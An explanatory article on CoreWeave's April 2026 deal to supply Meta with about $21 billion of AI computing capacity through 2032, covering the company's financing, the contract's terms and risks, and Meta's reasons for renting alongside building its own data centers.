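# CoreWeave's $21 billion AI cloud capacity deal with Meta (April 2026)

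## CoreWeave, Meta and the deal announced in April 2026

On April 9, 2026, CoreWeave announced that Meta Platforms, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had committed to buy about $21 billion of computing capacity from it through December 2032. CoreWeave is an American company that rents out computing systems built for artificial intelligence (AI). In its press release, CoreWeave (2026) said that the capacity would be spread across several locations and would include some of the first installations of Vera Rubin, a new generation of systems from the chip designer Nvidia. The stated use is inference, or running a finished AI model to answer requests.

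CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on the same day, gives a more exact account. The $21 billion commitment combines a new order that Meta signed on March 31 with Meta's exercise of an option for more capacity under an earlier order. CoreWeave did not disclose how the money is divided between them. The body of the filing refers only to "cloud computing capacity" and does not mention inference, so it seems safer to read inference as Meta's present plan for the machines than as a limit on what it may run on them.

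CoreWeave's new $21 billion deal with Meta adds to a similar $14.2 billion deal from September 2025, according to Reuters' *Meta, CoreWeave deepen AI cloud partnership with fresh $21 billion deal* (2026). Together they make up the $35 billion in Meta contracts that CoreWeave claimed in Bloomberg's *CoreWeave, Meta Strike Latest $21 Billion Deal for AI Computing* (2026). Most of that total is for capacity that CoreWeave had yet to deliver. According to Estrada's *Tens of billions in days* (2026), the new agreement runs from 2027 to 2032. Spread evenly over those six years, $21 billion comes to $3.5 billion a year, compared with CoreWeave's 2025 revenue of $5.1 billion from all its customers.

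CoreWeave also borrowed heavily in the same fortnight. On March 30, one day before Meta signed the new order, a CoreWeave subsidiary took out a loan of up to $8.5 billion to pay for servers and other equipment that a customer contract required. CoreWeave (2026) did not name the customer in its filing on the loan, but contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion back it, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). Alongside the April announcement, CoreWeave offered investors senior notes, which are ordinary company bonds, and convertible notes, which holders may exchange for shares or their cash value. In December, investors lent another $4.35 billion for chips that will serve Meta at a data center in Dalton, Georgia, according to *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026), published by the Chinese financial news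 site 金融界.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 10, 2023 | CoreWeave and Meta sign their master services agreement, the framework contract that governs every order Meta places |
| September 2025 | Meta places an order worth about $14.2 billion |
| March 30, 2026 | A CoreWeave subsidiary signs the credit agreement for the $8.5 billion March loan; CoreWeave announces the closing a day later |
| March 31, 2026 | Meta signs the new order form, a document that reserves specific capacity for a specific period and price |
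| April 9, 2026 | CoreWeave announces the $21 billion commitment and offers senior notes and convertible notes |
| December 2026 | Investors buy the Dalton loan of about $4.35 billion |

### From mining cryptocurrency to renting out GPUs

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that carries out many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images on screens, but they also suit other repetitive arithmetic, including cryptocurrency mining, in which computers compete to solve numerical puzzles for a reward in digital coins.

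Three commodities traders, Michael Intrator, Brian Venturo and Brannin McBee, founded CoreWeave with Peter Salanki in 2017. The company, then called Atlantic Crypto, bought Nvidia GPUs to mine ethereum. Cryptocurrency prices crashed in 2018, and the next year the founders renamed the company and began renting the GPUs to firms that needed computing power. It therefore already owned GPUs and knew how to run them when demand from AI developers grew rapidly in 2022 and 2023.

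AI developers need GPUs because a large model is essentially billions of numbers, and both building and using it consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. To build a model, which is called training, thousands of GPUs work together, often for weeks, adjusting its numbers until its outputs improve. Using the model, which is called inference, takes much less work per request, but the requests keep coming for as long as people use the product. Training and inference can require different sites. CoreWeave says in its *2025 Annual Report* that its smaller sites support inference close to users, where a quick response matters, and that its larger ones can hold big training jobs, for which distance matters less. It adds that customers can switch the same capacity between the two.

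CoreWeave's revenue rose from $229 million in 2023 to $1.9 billion in 2024 and $5.1 billion in 2025, while its net loss grew from $594 million to $863 million and then $1.2 billion. Over the same period, it went from 10 data centers to 43. It listed on Nasdaq in March 2025.

A few customers account for most of CoreWeave's business. When the company filed to go public, Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft had supplied 62% of its 2024 revenue. Meta was then one of its smaller customers. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, became a large customer in 2025. CoreWeave's backlog, the contracted revenue it has not yet earned, is spread more widely than the revenue it has already earned. At the end of 2025 no customer made up more than 35% of the backlog, compared with 85% a year earlier. After the first quarter of 2026 the backlog stood near $100 billion. Meta's two commitments would be roughly a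 third of that, so the April deal reduced CoreWeave's reliance on Microsoft partly by making it rely heavily on Meta.

Nvidia designs the GPUs that CoreWeave buys, rents computing capacity from CoreWeave, and owns a stake in the company. It invested another $2 billion in January 2026.

### What a neocloud sells

People in the industry call CoreWeave a neocloud, a company that mainly rents out computing systems built for AI. Amazon and Microsoft run general clouds, which host websites, databases, office software and many other services, including AI. A typical general cloud customer rents part of a server by the hour or even by the second and gives it back when the work is done. Software divides each server among several customers, and the provider bears the cost of idle capacity.

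Meta reserves a specified amount of capacity for years ahead, and CoreWeave dedicates the machines to Meta alone. Most of CoreWeave's customers sign contracts of this kind on a take-or-pay basis, meaning they pay for the capacity CoreWeave makes available whether or not they use it. At the end of 2025, these contracts averaged about five years. CoreWeave also sells GPU time on demand, much as a general cloud does, but it relies on the long contracts to build and borrow.

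They also let CoreWeave sign the customer first, show the contract to lenders, and buy the machines with the borrowed money, whereas a seller of computing by the hour has to build first and hope that users come. Intrator, the chief executive, told shareholders in the annual report that the founders had resolved to "never outrun our contracts". The rule is sensible and protects the company against filling data centers with chips that nobody has ordered, but not against finishing a data center late.

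### Some terms from finance

Capital expenditure is spending on things that last for years, such as chips, buildings and power equipment. A company pays for them upfront and earns the money back slowly, so a fast-growing neocloud can have full order books and still run short of cash. 金融界 reported that analysts expect CoreWeave to spend about $46 billion on capital expenditure in 2027 and use up more than $27 billion of cash.

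A bond is a loan that investors can sell to one another. Its interest payments are fixed, so when its price falls, a new buyer gets a higher yield, which is the annual return if the borrower pays everything it owes. For example, a bond that pays $10 a year for six years and then repays its $100 face value yields 10% to someone who buys it for $100 and about 17% to someone who buys it for $75. At the end of November 2026, CoreWeave's bond due in 2032 traded below 75 cents per dollar of face value, at a yield of roughly 16.7%, according to 中财网's *CoreWeave借Meta芯片抵押获43亿低息贷款 避开垃圾评级高成本* (2026). A yield that high suggests that investors see a real chance of not getting all their money back. It also roughly indicates the interest rate CoreWeave would have to pay on new bonds of the same kind.

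A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Ratings of BBB- or higher (Baa3 on Moody's scale) count as investment grade, and everything lower is speculative grade, or junk. Many insurers and pension funds can hold little or no junk debt. Agencies rate particular debts as well as whole companies, and the two ratings can differ widely. Fitch, Moody's and S&P all rate CoreWeave as junk, but when the company closed the March loan, it announced that Moody's had rated the loan A3, three steps above the bottom of investment grade, and that the agency DBRS had given it the equivalent rating, A (low).

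Most of that gap comes from security. If a borrower stops paying, a secured lender can seize specific assets that the borrower pledged in advance, while unsecured lenders share whatever is left. The March loan and the Dalton loan are both secured, and each was made to a special-purpose borrower, a subsidiary that holds one project's equipment, contract and debt and is legally separate from CoreWeave. The senior notes are unsecured. When banks were marketing the Dalton loan at the start of December, it offered a yield of about 7.6%, while CoreWeave's unsecured bond due in 2032 yielded about 16%, according to 金融界's *CoreWeave以Meta GPU租约抵押寻求43亿美元贷款 收益率7.6%* (2026).

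### Who supplies the money, and who can lose it

CoreWeave has to buy the servers, install them and get them running before most of Meta's $21 billion in payments start. Lenders and bondholders supply most of the money in the meantime, and shareholders would absorb the first losses. Customers advance some of it too. According to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026), Intrator expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits from customers within three months. The contract, the machines, the loans and the bonds all affect who supplies the money and who loses if the capacity arrives late or is no longer wanted.

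Delays hurt CoreWeave first, because Meta's duty to pay depends on CoreWeave delivering a working service, while CoreWeave owes interest on the money it has already borrowed either way. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave*, an investment newsletter, concluded from the company's filings that the customer holds the options, the lender holds the collateral and CoreWeave is left with the obligations. That looks about right for a data center that falls behind schedule.

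If the capacity arrives on time but Meta does not need it, a take-or-pay contract would require Meta to keep paying for idle machines until 2032. CoreWeave's own risk would begin afterwards, when it would have to find new users for GPUs that were several years old. The secured lenders can fall back on Meta's payments and the chips, but the payments would not start if CoreWeave did not deliver, and the chips would sell for little if demand for AI computing had collapsed.

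Luke Yang, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, told Estrada that one or two percentage points of extra interest "can completely break the business model" of companies with as much debt as CoreWeave. CoreWeave owed about $42.7 billion by December 2026, so one more percentage point on all of it would cost about $427 million a year, more than a third of the company's net loss for 2025.

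## What the contract commits each company to do

Meta's $21 billion commitment falls under CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* of December 2023, a framework contract that is fourteen pages long without its exhibits and contains no quantities, prices or delivery dates. Much of it consists of standard cloud contract terms, such as requirements that Meta use strong passwords and update its billing details if its credit card number changes.

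The commercial terms, including the payment schedule, are in the order forms. If an order form conflicts with the framework, the order form prevails. The framework stays in force until every order under it has expired or ended.

CoreWeave published the framework with some figures blacked out, but it attached only a press release to its April filing, so the new order form remains private. That form could override almost any general term in the framework, which limits what outsiders can conclude from the framework alone.

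Under the general terms, CoreWeave owns and maintains all the equipment and keeps Meta's data secure. It must get Meta's written approval before subcontracting any of the work. Meta pays the fees and follows CoreWeave's acceptable use policy. Meta may use the capacity only for its own business and may not rent or transfer it to anyone else without CoreWeave's written approval, a restriction that would matter if Meta had more computing power than it needed.

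### How the $21 billion divides

CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026), filed April 9, gives a separate end date for each part of the commitment. The new capacity runs through December 20, 2032, and the capacity from the exercised option runs through April 10, 2032. The filing identifies the source of the option only as "a previous order form".

The previous order is probably the one from September 2025, as the trade publication StorageNewsletter reported. It said Meta signed that order on September 25, 2025, for a period ending on December 14, 2031. The order gave Meta access to Nvidia's GB300 systems, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Inks $14 Billion Meta Deal, Highlighting AI Demand* (2025). The identification is slightly uncertain because StorageNewsletter described the March 2026 order as only the second under the framework, but Intrator told Bloomberg in September 2025 that Meta had liked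 CoreWeave's infrastructure "in earlier contracts". If Meta had placed other orders since 2023, one of those could have contained the option.

The option let Meta decide later whether it needed the extra machines while CoreWeave kept the offer open. CoreWeave has not published the option's price, size or deadline. Once Meta exercised the option, it owed the money on much the same terms as the rest of the commitment.

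The dollar split is undisclosed, but a rough guess is about $16 billion for the new order and $5 billion for the option on the September order. Bloomberg reported that Meta contracts worth at least $19 billion backed the March loan, nearly $5 billion more than the $14.2 billion September order. The loan matures on March 31, 2032, ten days before the optional capacity ends, according to CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026) on the loan. If the September order and its option together secure the loan, the option would account for the extra $5 billion. But Meta's earlier contracts might account for it instead, and the April filing contains nothing to check the guess against.

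CoreWeave also wrote that Meta had "initially committed" to pay the $21 billion, and that the two companies can amend the orders by mutual agreement, so the total could rise or fall later. Meta cannot reduce it on its own under the general terms.

### When Meta has to pay

CoreWeave's April filing makes the $21 billion subject to "satisfaction of delivery and availability of service requirements" and to each side's right to terminate. CoreWeave has kept the documents containing those requirements private. The framework contains no delivery timetable and no procedure for acceptance, the step in which a customer tests new machines and agrees that they work. The order forms very likely cover both, because CoreWeave could not otherwise know when to start billing.

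Once the machines are running, poor service can reduce what Meta pays. Customers usually receive such reductions as service credits, which lower a later bill. The framework leaves service levels to Exhibit H, which the filed copy lists by title only. The best public evidence comes from DBRS, which rated the March loan and is quoted in *Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong*, a May 2026 newsletter article. DBRS wrote that the customer deducts money from its payments if availability falls below certain thresholds. It considered the thresholds "highly achievable" and expected CoreWeave to be able to absorb a fair amount of downtime before any deductions began. The passage is fairly reassuring about Meta's payments, even though the article quoting it recommends betting against CoreWeave's unsecured debt.

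Meta cannot make such deductions on its own. The framework bars it from withholding any amount due to CoreWeave, or offsetting it against money CoreWeave owes Meta, "for any reason". A deduction has to come from the order form or the service-level exhibit. Some interruptions may earn no credit. CoreWeave can take one planned 48-hour maintenance window each quarter, or up to 192 hours a year, about 2% of the time. It can also schedule shorter windows and suspend the service for emergency maintenance or security reasons, and the framework frees it from liability for the interruption.

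CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI allows fewer reasons for suspending service than Meta's framework agreement does, and it generally cancels the fees for whatever CoreWeave does not provide during a suspension. Meta may have negotiated something similar in its order forms, but its framework agreement has no such general rule.

**Prepayment.** The framework refers several times to prepaid fees but does not require any. *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that managers told investors on CoreWeave's November 2026 earnings call that customers had prepaid on 70% of the year's deals, in some cases for the full contract value. Whether Meta prepaid is unknown. This greatly affects how much Meta could lose, since a customer that has paid nothing in advance has nothing to reclaim.

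**Termination for cause.** Either company may end the agreement if the other commits a material (serious) breach and fails to fix it within a set period after written notice. Either may also terminate if the other enters bankruptcy or a similar proceeding, although American bankruptcy law generally makes such clauses hard to enforce. If a direct competitor of Meta bought CoreWeave, Meta could terminate after giving notice. Meta has no right under the framework to terminate merely because its plans have changed.

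If Meta terminates because of CoreWeave's breach, CoreWeave refunds any prepaid fees for the remaining period. If CoreWeave terminates because of Meta's breach, Meta owes all the remaining fees on all its order forms. CoreWeave may then rent or sell the machines to someone else, but must deduct the proceeds from Meta's bill. For example, if $400 million in fees remained and CoreWeave earned $250 million from a new customer, Meta would owe $150 million.

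**Refunds after long delays.** CoreWeave is not liable for delays caused by events beyond its reasonable control (force majeure). The framework's examples include floods, strikes, pandemics and a regional shortage of adequate power. If such a delay lasts long enough, Meta may terminate without cost and recover all its prepaid fees. Under a separate provision, Meta need not pay for services that CoreWeave fails to provide because of the event, but only once the event has continued for a certain time.

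CoreWeave redacted the length of both periods, along with several other figures that determine how strong each side's rights are.

| What CoreWeave redacted | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Time allowed to fix a material breach | How soon the other side can terminate |
| Length of a force majeure delay before Meta may terminate | When Meta can leave and reclaim its prepaid fees |
| Length of a force majeure event before payments stop | How long Meta might pay for a service it is not receiving |
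| Number of missed payments, and the period over which they count | When CoreWeave may terminate without giving Meta another chance to pay |
| Cap on each company's total liability | How much either could recover in damages |
| A sentence on exceptions to the liability limits | Whether some claims escape the limits |
| Notice period after a takeover by a competitor | How quickly the other side could leave |

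### How far "take-or-pay" goes

CoreWeave describes 98% of its revenue as committed take-or-pay, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The main text of its framework with Meta does not use the phrase "take-or-pay", but several of the terms have that effect. Fees depend on usage only for computing bought on demand. For reserved capacity, Meta owes what the order form requires even if it leaves the machines idle, and it cannot sublet them without permission. The cap on liability does not apply to Meta's fees, and if Meta stopped paying, it could owe the balance on every order at once.

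The label seems fair for capacity that CoreWeave has delivered and kept running, but it is misleading if an investor takes it to mean that CoreWeave will receive the full $21 billion even if some of the machines never come into service.

Cape Fear Advisors set out four ways a customer's payments could shrink or stop: a long delay, a breach, an amendment that both sides sign, and the end of the contract. Only delay and breach depend on CoreWeave's performance. An amendment needs CoreWeave's consent, but CoreWeave may find it hard to refuse if it is late with one order and hopes to win the next.

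There is also some evidence that CoreWeave contracts can start out firm and later become cancellable. In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave moved $1.9 billion of prepaid money out of deferred revenue (payments for services not yet provided) "as contracts became cancellable". It had moved $1.3 billion out of the same account earlier in the year. By the end of June, that money was no longer in its customer liabilities, and CoreWeave did not disclose where it had gone. Cape Fear Advisors did not name the customers involved, so the changes may have nothing to do with Meta.

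Cape Fear Advisors compared CoreWeave's cloud agreements with a lease under which SpaceX rents GPUs from a company managed by the investment firm Apollo. SpaceX reportedly has to pay even if the equipment fails, so a lender to that project depends mainly on SpaceX's ability to pay. A lender that relies on an ordinary CoreWeave order also needs CoreWeave to install the machines and keep them working.

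Meta could have to pay for machines while it cannot use them, unless an order form or the service-level exhibit provides otherwise. During a force majeure event, the framework excuses Meta from paying only after the redacted period has passed, and it offers no automatic discount for maintenance. The newsletter's summary, that Meta pays for the services it receives, therefore slightly understates what Meta may owe.

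### Whether Meta can cancel over poor performance

Cape Fear Advisors argues that the customer holds the options. That seems to conflict with press reports on the Dalton loan, which cite Fitch's view that Meta cannot cancel the Dalton contract over CoreWeave's performance.

Both can be true, because a right to cancel is different from a right to pay less. If half the servers at a site failed for a month, a customer with no right to cancel might still pay only half the usual fee until the servers came back. The lenders would lose some income for that month but keep the contract. If the customer could cancel, the lenders might lose several years of income. Fitch was addressing that larger loss, while Cape Fear Advisors were concerned with whether each payment comes due at all.

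The Dalton contract could differ from the published framework because an order form prevails over the framework in a conflict. The framework allows termination for an uncured material breach, but an order form can remove that right. Companies also often treat the construction and operating periods differently, so Meta might be able to terminate if the building never opens but not once the machines are running. The reported statement about performance does not show how the Dalton contract treats a late start.

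The same protection does not appear to cover the $21 billion commitment. CoreWeave stated in its April filing that either party may terminate the framework "and any order thereunder including the Order Form" for cause. The Order Form is the order Meta signed on March 31. The credit agreement for the March loan, as quoted in *Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong*, also contains a safeguard for lenders that takes effect if a material breach gives the customer or the borrower a right to terminate under the framework. The lenders would hardly have needed that wording if the customer had given up the right.

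The lenders at Dalton may have obtained a stronger promise from Meta than CoreWeave had on its earlier orders. A few days before the loan's sale, Cape Fear Advisors suggested that an unconditional promise to pay might be one reason for the loan's low interest rate. Fitch's reported view is consistent with such a promise, but also with a weaker one in which Meta gives up its right to cancel but can still make deductions for bad service. Neither version would change the terms of Meta's other orders.

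### A batch of servers arrives six months late

The figures in this example are invented because the real ones are private. CoreWeave promises Meta a batch of servers for the start of January 2027. Meta reserves the batch for 72 months, until the end of 2032, at $10 million a month, or $720 million in all, and prepays $72 million. CoreWeave doesn't get the servers working until the start of July.

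Between January and June, Meta should owe no monthly fees for the batch, because CoreWeave has not met the delivery condition. Meta still has to pay for every other batch that is running. Even if it believes CoreWeave owes it compensation, it may not deduct the money from those bills.

CoreWeave collects $60 million less during the six-month delay. Whether it loses that money or receives it later depends on the order form. If the batch has a fixed end date, Meta pays for only 66 months, a total of $660 million. If the period starts when the servers are ready, Meta still pays $720 million, with the last payments in 2033. The April filing gives a single end date for the new capacity, December 20, 2032, which suggests that CoreWeave would lose the money, but an order form could easily extend the period for late batches.

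The meaning of "ready" also affects CoreWeave's revenue. If the servers were installed on July 1 but took six more weeks to pass Meta's tests, CoreWeave might go without another $15 million. The published framework does not define the tests or include a way to resolve disputes about them.

What Meta can recover depends on why the servers were late. If CoreWeave planned the installation badly, Meta could argue that six months' delay is a material breach and give formal notice. CoreWeave would then have a set period, whose length is redacted, to fix the problem. Meta could terminate for that breach only if CoreWeave missed this deadline, and could then reclaim its prepaid fees for the rest of the term. For a batch that had never operated, that should be the whole $72 million.

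Compensation for losses caused by the delay would be harder to get. If Meta rented similar servers elsewhere for $13 million a month, $3 million more than the contract price, it would spend an extra $18 million over the six-month delay. The framework generally excludes claims for the cost of a replacement service, lost profits and business interruption. Meta could still claim other direct losses up to the redacted cap, and an order form might include a fixed penalty for each day of delay, as construction contracts often do.

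If a regional power shortage had caused the delay, CoreWeave would owe no damages, and Meta could leave only if the delay exceeded a limit that is redacted in the contract. Cape Fear Advisors found that OpenAI may end an order after a force majeure delay of 30 days. If Meta had the same limit, it could leave at the end of January with its $72 million. If its limit were nine months, it could not leave on this ground, because the servers arrived after six.

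The companies would probably argue about the cause of a delay. CoreWeave might say that a late shipment from Nvidia or a landlord's unfinished building was beyond its reasonable control, and Meta might reply that choosing reliable suppliers is CoreWeave's job. Similar disputes are already appearing elsewhere. In September 2026, Oracle sent a force majeure notice to the developer of a data center campus in New Mexico and sought to defer its payments if the campus was not ready in 2028, according to reports collected by Cape Fear Advisors. Oracle maintained that such notices alone do not establish a delay.

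Termination may also be too broad a remedy for a single late batch. The framework's force majeure clause lets Meta terminate "this Agreement", and its clause on breaches covers the agreement together with each order form. Read literally, these clauses would require Meta to give up all its working servers to get rid of the late ones. CoreWeave's April filing refers to terminating "any order", which suggests that Meta can terminate more narrowly, but the framework does not explain how Meta would cancel one batch and keep the rest.

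Meta could have difficulty getting a refund even if it had a clear right to one. Cape Fear Advisors pointed out that CoreWeave may already have spent much of a customer's prepayment on construction. Meta owns none of the equipment, and the published framework gives it no security for the money. If CoreWeave were short of cash, Meta might have to wait alongside CoreWeave's other unsecured creditors.

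For those reasons, a customer that still needed the computing power would probably wait for the servers and negotiate. In a similar case, CoreWeave amended an earlier loan on December 31, 2025, to match a later delivery schedule. *Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong* identified the affected customer as OpenAI. The lenders postponed until October 2027 the first test of whether the project earned enough to cover its debt payments. As of late November 2026, CoreWeave had disclosed no refund or termination under its customer contracts, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

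## Why Meta rents computing capacity while building its own data centers

Meta ordered the $21 billion of capacity during the largest construction program in its history. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Meta expected capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion for the year. The April deal will cost Meta about $3.5 billion in an average year, roughly what it spends on its own equipment and buildings in nine days. Meta could have afforded to buy these machines, so it is not renting them for lack of money.

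### What Meta is building

In January, Meta gave its first range for 2026 capital spending, with a top figure of $135 billion (Goldman, 2026, *Meta beats on Q4 revenue*). It has revised the range three times since.

| Date of forecast | Expected capital expenditure for 2026 |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | $115–135 billion |
| April 2026 | $125–145 billion |
| July 2026 | $130–145 billion |
| October 2026 | $135–145 billion |

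Meta has not changed the top of the range since April. It raised only the bottom in July and October, which suggests that it had become more certain of spending the money, not that it had expanded its plans for the year. According to Melissa Otto of S&P Global, quoted by Gerut, analysts expected about $140 billion before the October results, almost double the 2025 figure.

*Meta's CFO Says "Our Expectation Is That Compute Will Be Even More Central"* (Bleeker, 2026) reported that Meta executives hinted in April that spending would rise again in 2027. On the July earnings call, chief financial officer Susan Li declined to give a figure for that year and called infrastructure planning "highly dynamic" (Meta, 2026). Analysts then expected spending of $210 billion to $215 billion in 2027 and perhaps $265 billion in 2028, according to 中财网's *Meta资本支出或大幅上调 2027年规模将超2000亿* (2026).

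Much of the money goes into a few very large sites, which the industry measures by the electricity they can draw, usually in gigawatts. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

| Site | Planned power | Date Meta gave when it announced the plan |
|---|---|---|
| New Albany, Ohio ("Prometheus") | 1 gigawatt | 2026 |
| Lebanon, Indiana | 1 gigawatt | Late 2027 or early 2028 |
| El Paso, Texas | 1 gigawatt | 2028 |
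| Richland Parish, Louisiana ("Hyperion") | More than 2 gigawatts, later up to 5 | 2030 for the first 2 gigawatts |

Meta shares the cost of this construction with outside investors. They own most of the Louisiana campus, and in July 2026 Meta announced a venture with the investment firm BlackRock to develop the El Paso site.

### What Meta rents

CoreWeave is one of several companies that supply Meta with computing capacity. Some of the contracts are known only from press reports, and their values are not strictly comparable.

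| Supplier | Known size of the contracts |
|---|---|
| CoreWeave | About $35 billion in two commitments, running to 2032 |
| Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam | About $3 billion over five years (November 2025) and up to $27 billion over five years (March 2026) |
| Google | More than $10 billion over six years, according to press reports in August 2025 |
| Oracle | About $20 billion under discussion in September 2025, according to Bloomberg; Oracle named Meta as a customer that December |
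| Crusoe, which builds data centers and runs an AI cloud | About 1.6 gigawatts (June 2026) |

The capacity from Crusoe alone would exceed what Meta plans to build in Ohio, Indiana or El Paso. Meta therefore rents on the same scale as it builds, even though its CoreWeave contract is small compared with its total spending.

Meta's quarterly report for the end of September 2026 gives totals for its commitments but does not break them down by supplier. Meta had signed non-cancelable contracts worth $454.52 billion, mostly for outside cloud services, servers, network equipment, energy for data centers, and hardware such as headsets, according to *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026). It had also signed leases worth $355.73 billion that had not yet begun. These run for up to 30 years, and the last begin in 2036. They cover mainly data centers, space in other companies' data centers and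 some network infrastructure, according to 凤凰网's *Meta开启AI超级投入，未来支出承诺逼近7000亿美元* (2026).

Both totals nearly doubled in six months. The March and September figures below come from 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026). The June figures for purchase commitments come from 凤凰网, and those for leases come from 蒋's *Meta大力投入AI基础设施* (2026).

| At the end of | Non-cancelable purchase commitments | Leases signed but not yet begun |
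|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $237.7 billion | $182.9 billion |
| June 2026 | $349.3 billion | About $279 billion |
| September 2026 | $454.5 billion | $355.7 billion |

Meta signed another $68 billion of leases in July, which is why some reports that summer put the total at about $347 billion.

The CoreWeave contracts could make up at most about 8% of Meta's purchase commitments in September, and probably less, since CoreWeave had already delivered some of the capacity from the earlier order. Adding the purchase commitments to capital expenditure would count many servers twice, because the cost of a server Meta has ordered moves from commitments to capital expenditure when the server arrives.

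The totals are too low in one respect. Meta counts only the minimum it must pay under contracts whose price or volume can vary, and it leaves out long-term clean energy contracts with no fixed volume.

Meta separately lists a further commitment of up to $14.72 billion over five years, because it will owe less if the cloud provider sells the capacity to someone else. Meta did not name the provider, but the terms closely match its March contract with Nebius, under which Meta agreed to take up to $15 billion of capacity that Nebius also hoped to sell to other customers. A provider would leave such capacity to Meta mainly when nobody else offered a better price. Meta has in effect insured the provider against weak demand, and in return it has a claim on capacity it might not otherwise get.

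Meta also relies on leases more than its rivals do. According to Sean, leases that had not yet begun totaled $130.5 billion at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and $164.9 billion at Amazon. Meta's total is larger than those two combined, although Alphabet and Amazon sell cloud services to outside customers and Meta has no comparable business.

### Getting capacity sooner

Speed is the best-supported reason for renting. Li told investors in July that Meta aimed to maximize its capacity in 2026 and 2027, and that "near term capacity is more valuable than long term capacity". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on the same call that a data center under construction has no value to Meta until it opens.

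Renting helps fill a gap in Meta's own construction schedule. Apart from the Ohio site, Meta's large campuses open around the end of 2027 or later, and the Louisiana campus will not reach 2 gigawatts until 2030. The new CoreWeave capacity starts in 2027. If CoreWeave delivers on time, Meta will get machines perhaps a year sooner than if it had started planning a new campus in early 2026.

Meta can also build fast. In Ohio, it housed some servers in large weatherproof tents to avoid waiting for permanent buildings. CoreWeave can be late, and Meta would gain little from a provider that missed its dates by a year.

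The length of the deal suggests that Meta expects to need CoreWeave's machines as well as its own. The contract runs until December 2032, by which time Meta's campuses in Indiana, Texas and Ohio should have been running for years. If Meta only needed capacity until those campuses opened, a two-year rental would have been enough, although CoreWeave might have refused one or charged much more for it, because its lenders want long contracts.

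In July, JPMorgan analyst Doug Anmuth asked Zuckerberg why Meta was buying capacity from others while receiving offers for its own. Anmuth suggested that the reason might be timing or a need for different chips for training and inference. Zuckerberg adopted neither explanation and answered that there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand" and that Meta had valuable uses of its own for whatever it could get.

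That answer fits the long contract better than the stopgap explanation does. It also weakens the view that Meta uses CoreWeave for inference because its own sites are better suited to training. Meta has not said it needs a neocloud for inference.

### Finding power and chips

Li described Meta as "supply constrained" for the foreseeable future, even in its established advertising and social media business. She said Meta had profitable uses for more capacity but could not get enough of it. She apparently said "demand" instead of "supply" on the call, and Meta corrected the word in the transcript.

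Electricity is one bottleneck in building data centers. A site that needs as much power as a city cannot simply connect to the local grid. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy is building three gas-fired power plants to serve Meta's campus. A neocloud that already has a power connection and a nearly finished building can offer Meta capacity that would take years to build from scratch.

Renting does not create new chips or power, however. CoreWeave buys its systems from Nvidia, as Meta does, and looks for sites in the same crowded market. The deal gives Meta access to chips and power that CoreWeave has already secured or can secure faster. If Meta had declined, another AI company would probably have rented them. The deal is therefore valuable to Meta but does not ease the industry's overall shortage of capacity.

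Meta rents complete computing systems from CoreWeave, paying for the chips, installation and daily operation as well as the building. A shortage of buildings does not explain this, because Meta could lease an empty data center and fill it with its own servers, as it seems to be doing under many of its $355.7 billion of leases. Renting complete systems makes most sense if CoreWeave can get the newest Nvidia systems working earlier than Meta could, or if Meta would rather not pay for so many chips at once.

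As further evidence of the shortage, Zuckerberg said Meta was receiving many offers for its computing capacity "at a significant premium over what we paid for it". If so, prices had risen since Meta signed its contracts, and locking in capacity early had been a good decision. But he did not name the bidders or their prices, and he had an interest in reassuring investors about Meta's spending.

### Avoiding a bet on one generation of chips

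Nvidia releases faster systems every year or two, and a company that buys too many of one generation may regret it. Renting might seem to leave this problem to the provider.

Under Li's plan for 2028, Meta tries to avoid such regrets by securing land and power now and leaving decisions about "buying chips and other big-ticket items" until later. Buildings and power connections last for decades and can serve whichever chips turn out best, including Meta's own designs. If demand is lower than expected, Meta can fill the buildings more slowly.

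The CoreWeave deal limits Meta's freedom to switch to newer chips. Meta has agreed to pay for the capacity until 2032, and at least part of it will be Vera Rubin systems, which will be about five years old by then. Meta normally writes off its own servers over five and a half years, so it is committed to these rented machines for about as long as it would expect to use its own. If a much better chip appears in 2029, Meta will still have to pay for the old ones, and it could not sell them to recover part of the cost.

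Renting protects Meta at the end of the contract, because CoreWeave bears the loss if the chips are worth almost nothing in 2033. The option on Meta's earlier order also gave it some freedom before it committed. But together these advantages give Meta little flexibility over the life of the deal, so flexibility explains the April commitment less well than the other usual reasons for renting.

### Paying over several years

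A company that rents servers pays for them monthly, apart from any prepayment, rather than when they arrive. If Meta had bought the equipment for the April commitment, most of the cost would have fallen in 2026 and 2027, when its other spending was already rising steeply.

Meta has recently had less cash to spare. Its free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, fell to minus $2.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026 from $10.6 billion a year earlier, Gerut reported. Li said on the October call that Meta held $82.4 billion in cash and securities and owed $83.7 billion at the end of September (东方财富网, *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会*, 2026).

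Meta also faces a $25 billion penalty, which a New Mexico judge imposed on October 21, according to *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026). The company intends to appeal and may have to post a bond in the meantime. The penalty came more than six months after the CoreWeave deal, so it cannot have been a reason for the deal, but it makes the slower payments more useful.

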